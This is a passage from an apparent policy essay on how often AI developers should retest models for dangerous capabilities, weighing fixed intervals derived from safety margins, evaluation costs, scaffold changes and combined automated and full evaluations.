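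A developer can derive a fixed retesting interval from the safety margin, as in the example above, where the upper estimate gave 4.8 months. The usual objections to fixed triggers are that they are expensive and arbitrary, and nobody has shown why three months is a better choice than four, but an interval derived this way need not be arbitrary. It would be rough, and the developer could shorten it whenever gains exceeded the estimate. Google DeepMind's framework already contains a version of this idea, an alert threshold meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

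The objection about cost is stronger for some tests than for others. Ten runs of AISI's whole hacking suite would cost under $8,000 at its average cost per attempt, which is trivial for a large developer. But skilled elicitation takes weeks of experts' time, and nobody could repeat something like the biology trial for every update. Haste can also make a test worse. Some of the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers, and a tighter deadline would probably not have improved them.

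Retesting a model whose weights have not changed is informative only if evaluators use new scaffolds, larger budgets or better prompts. Repeating the same test in the same scaffold will mostly reproduce the earlier score. The tasks may also need replacing, but this gives a developer a chance to drop a test that its model was about to fail, so METR wanted independent experts to scrutinise updated evaluations. Running the old and new versions of a test side by side at least once would show how much of any change in score came from the test.

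Combining fixed and flexible rules seems better than using either alone. A developer could run a lightweight automated test at fixed intervals and after every significant round of post-training, using the best available scaffold. It would run a full evaluation if the score rose by more than a preset margin, or if the upper estimate for the next interval crossed the danger threshold. The EU Code comes closest to this with its lighter tests at trigger points, but it lets companies choose those points. For this to work, a company would have to publish the interval and the margin before it saw the results.
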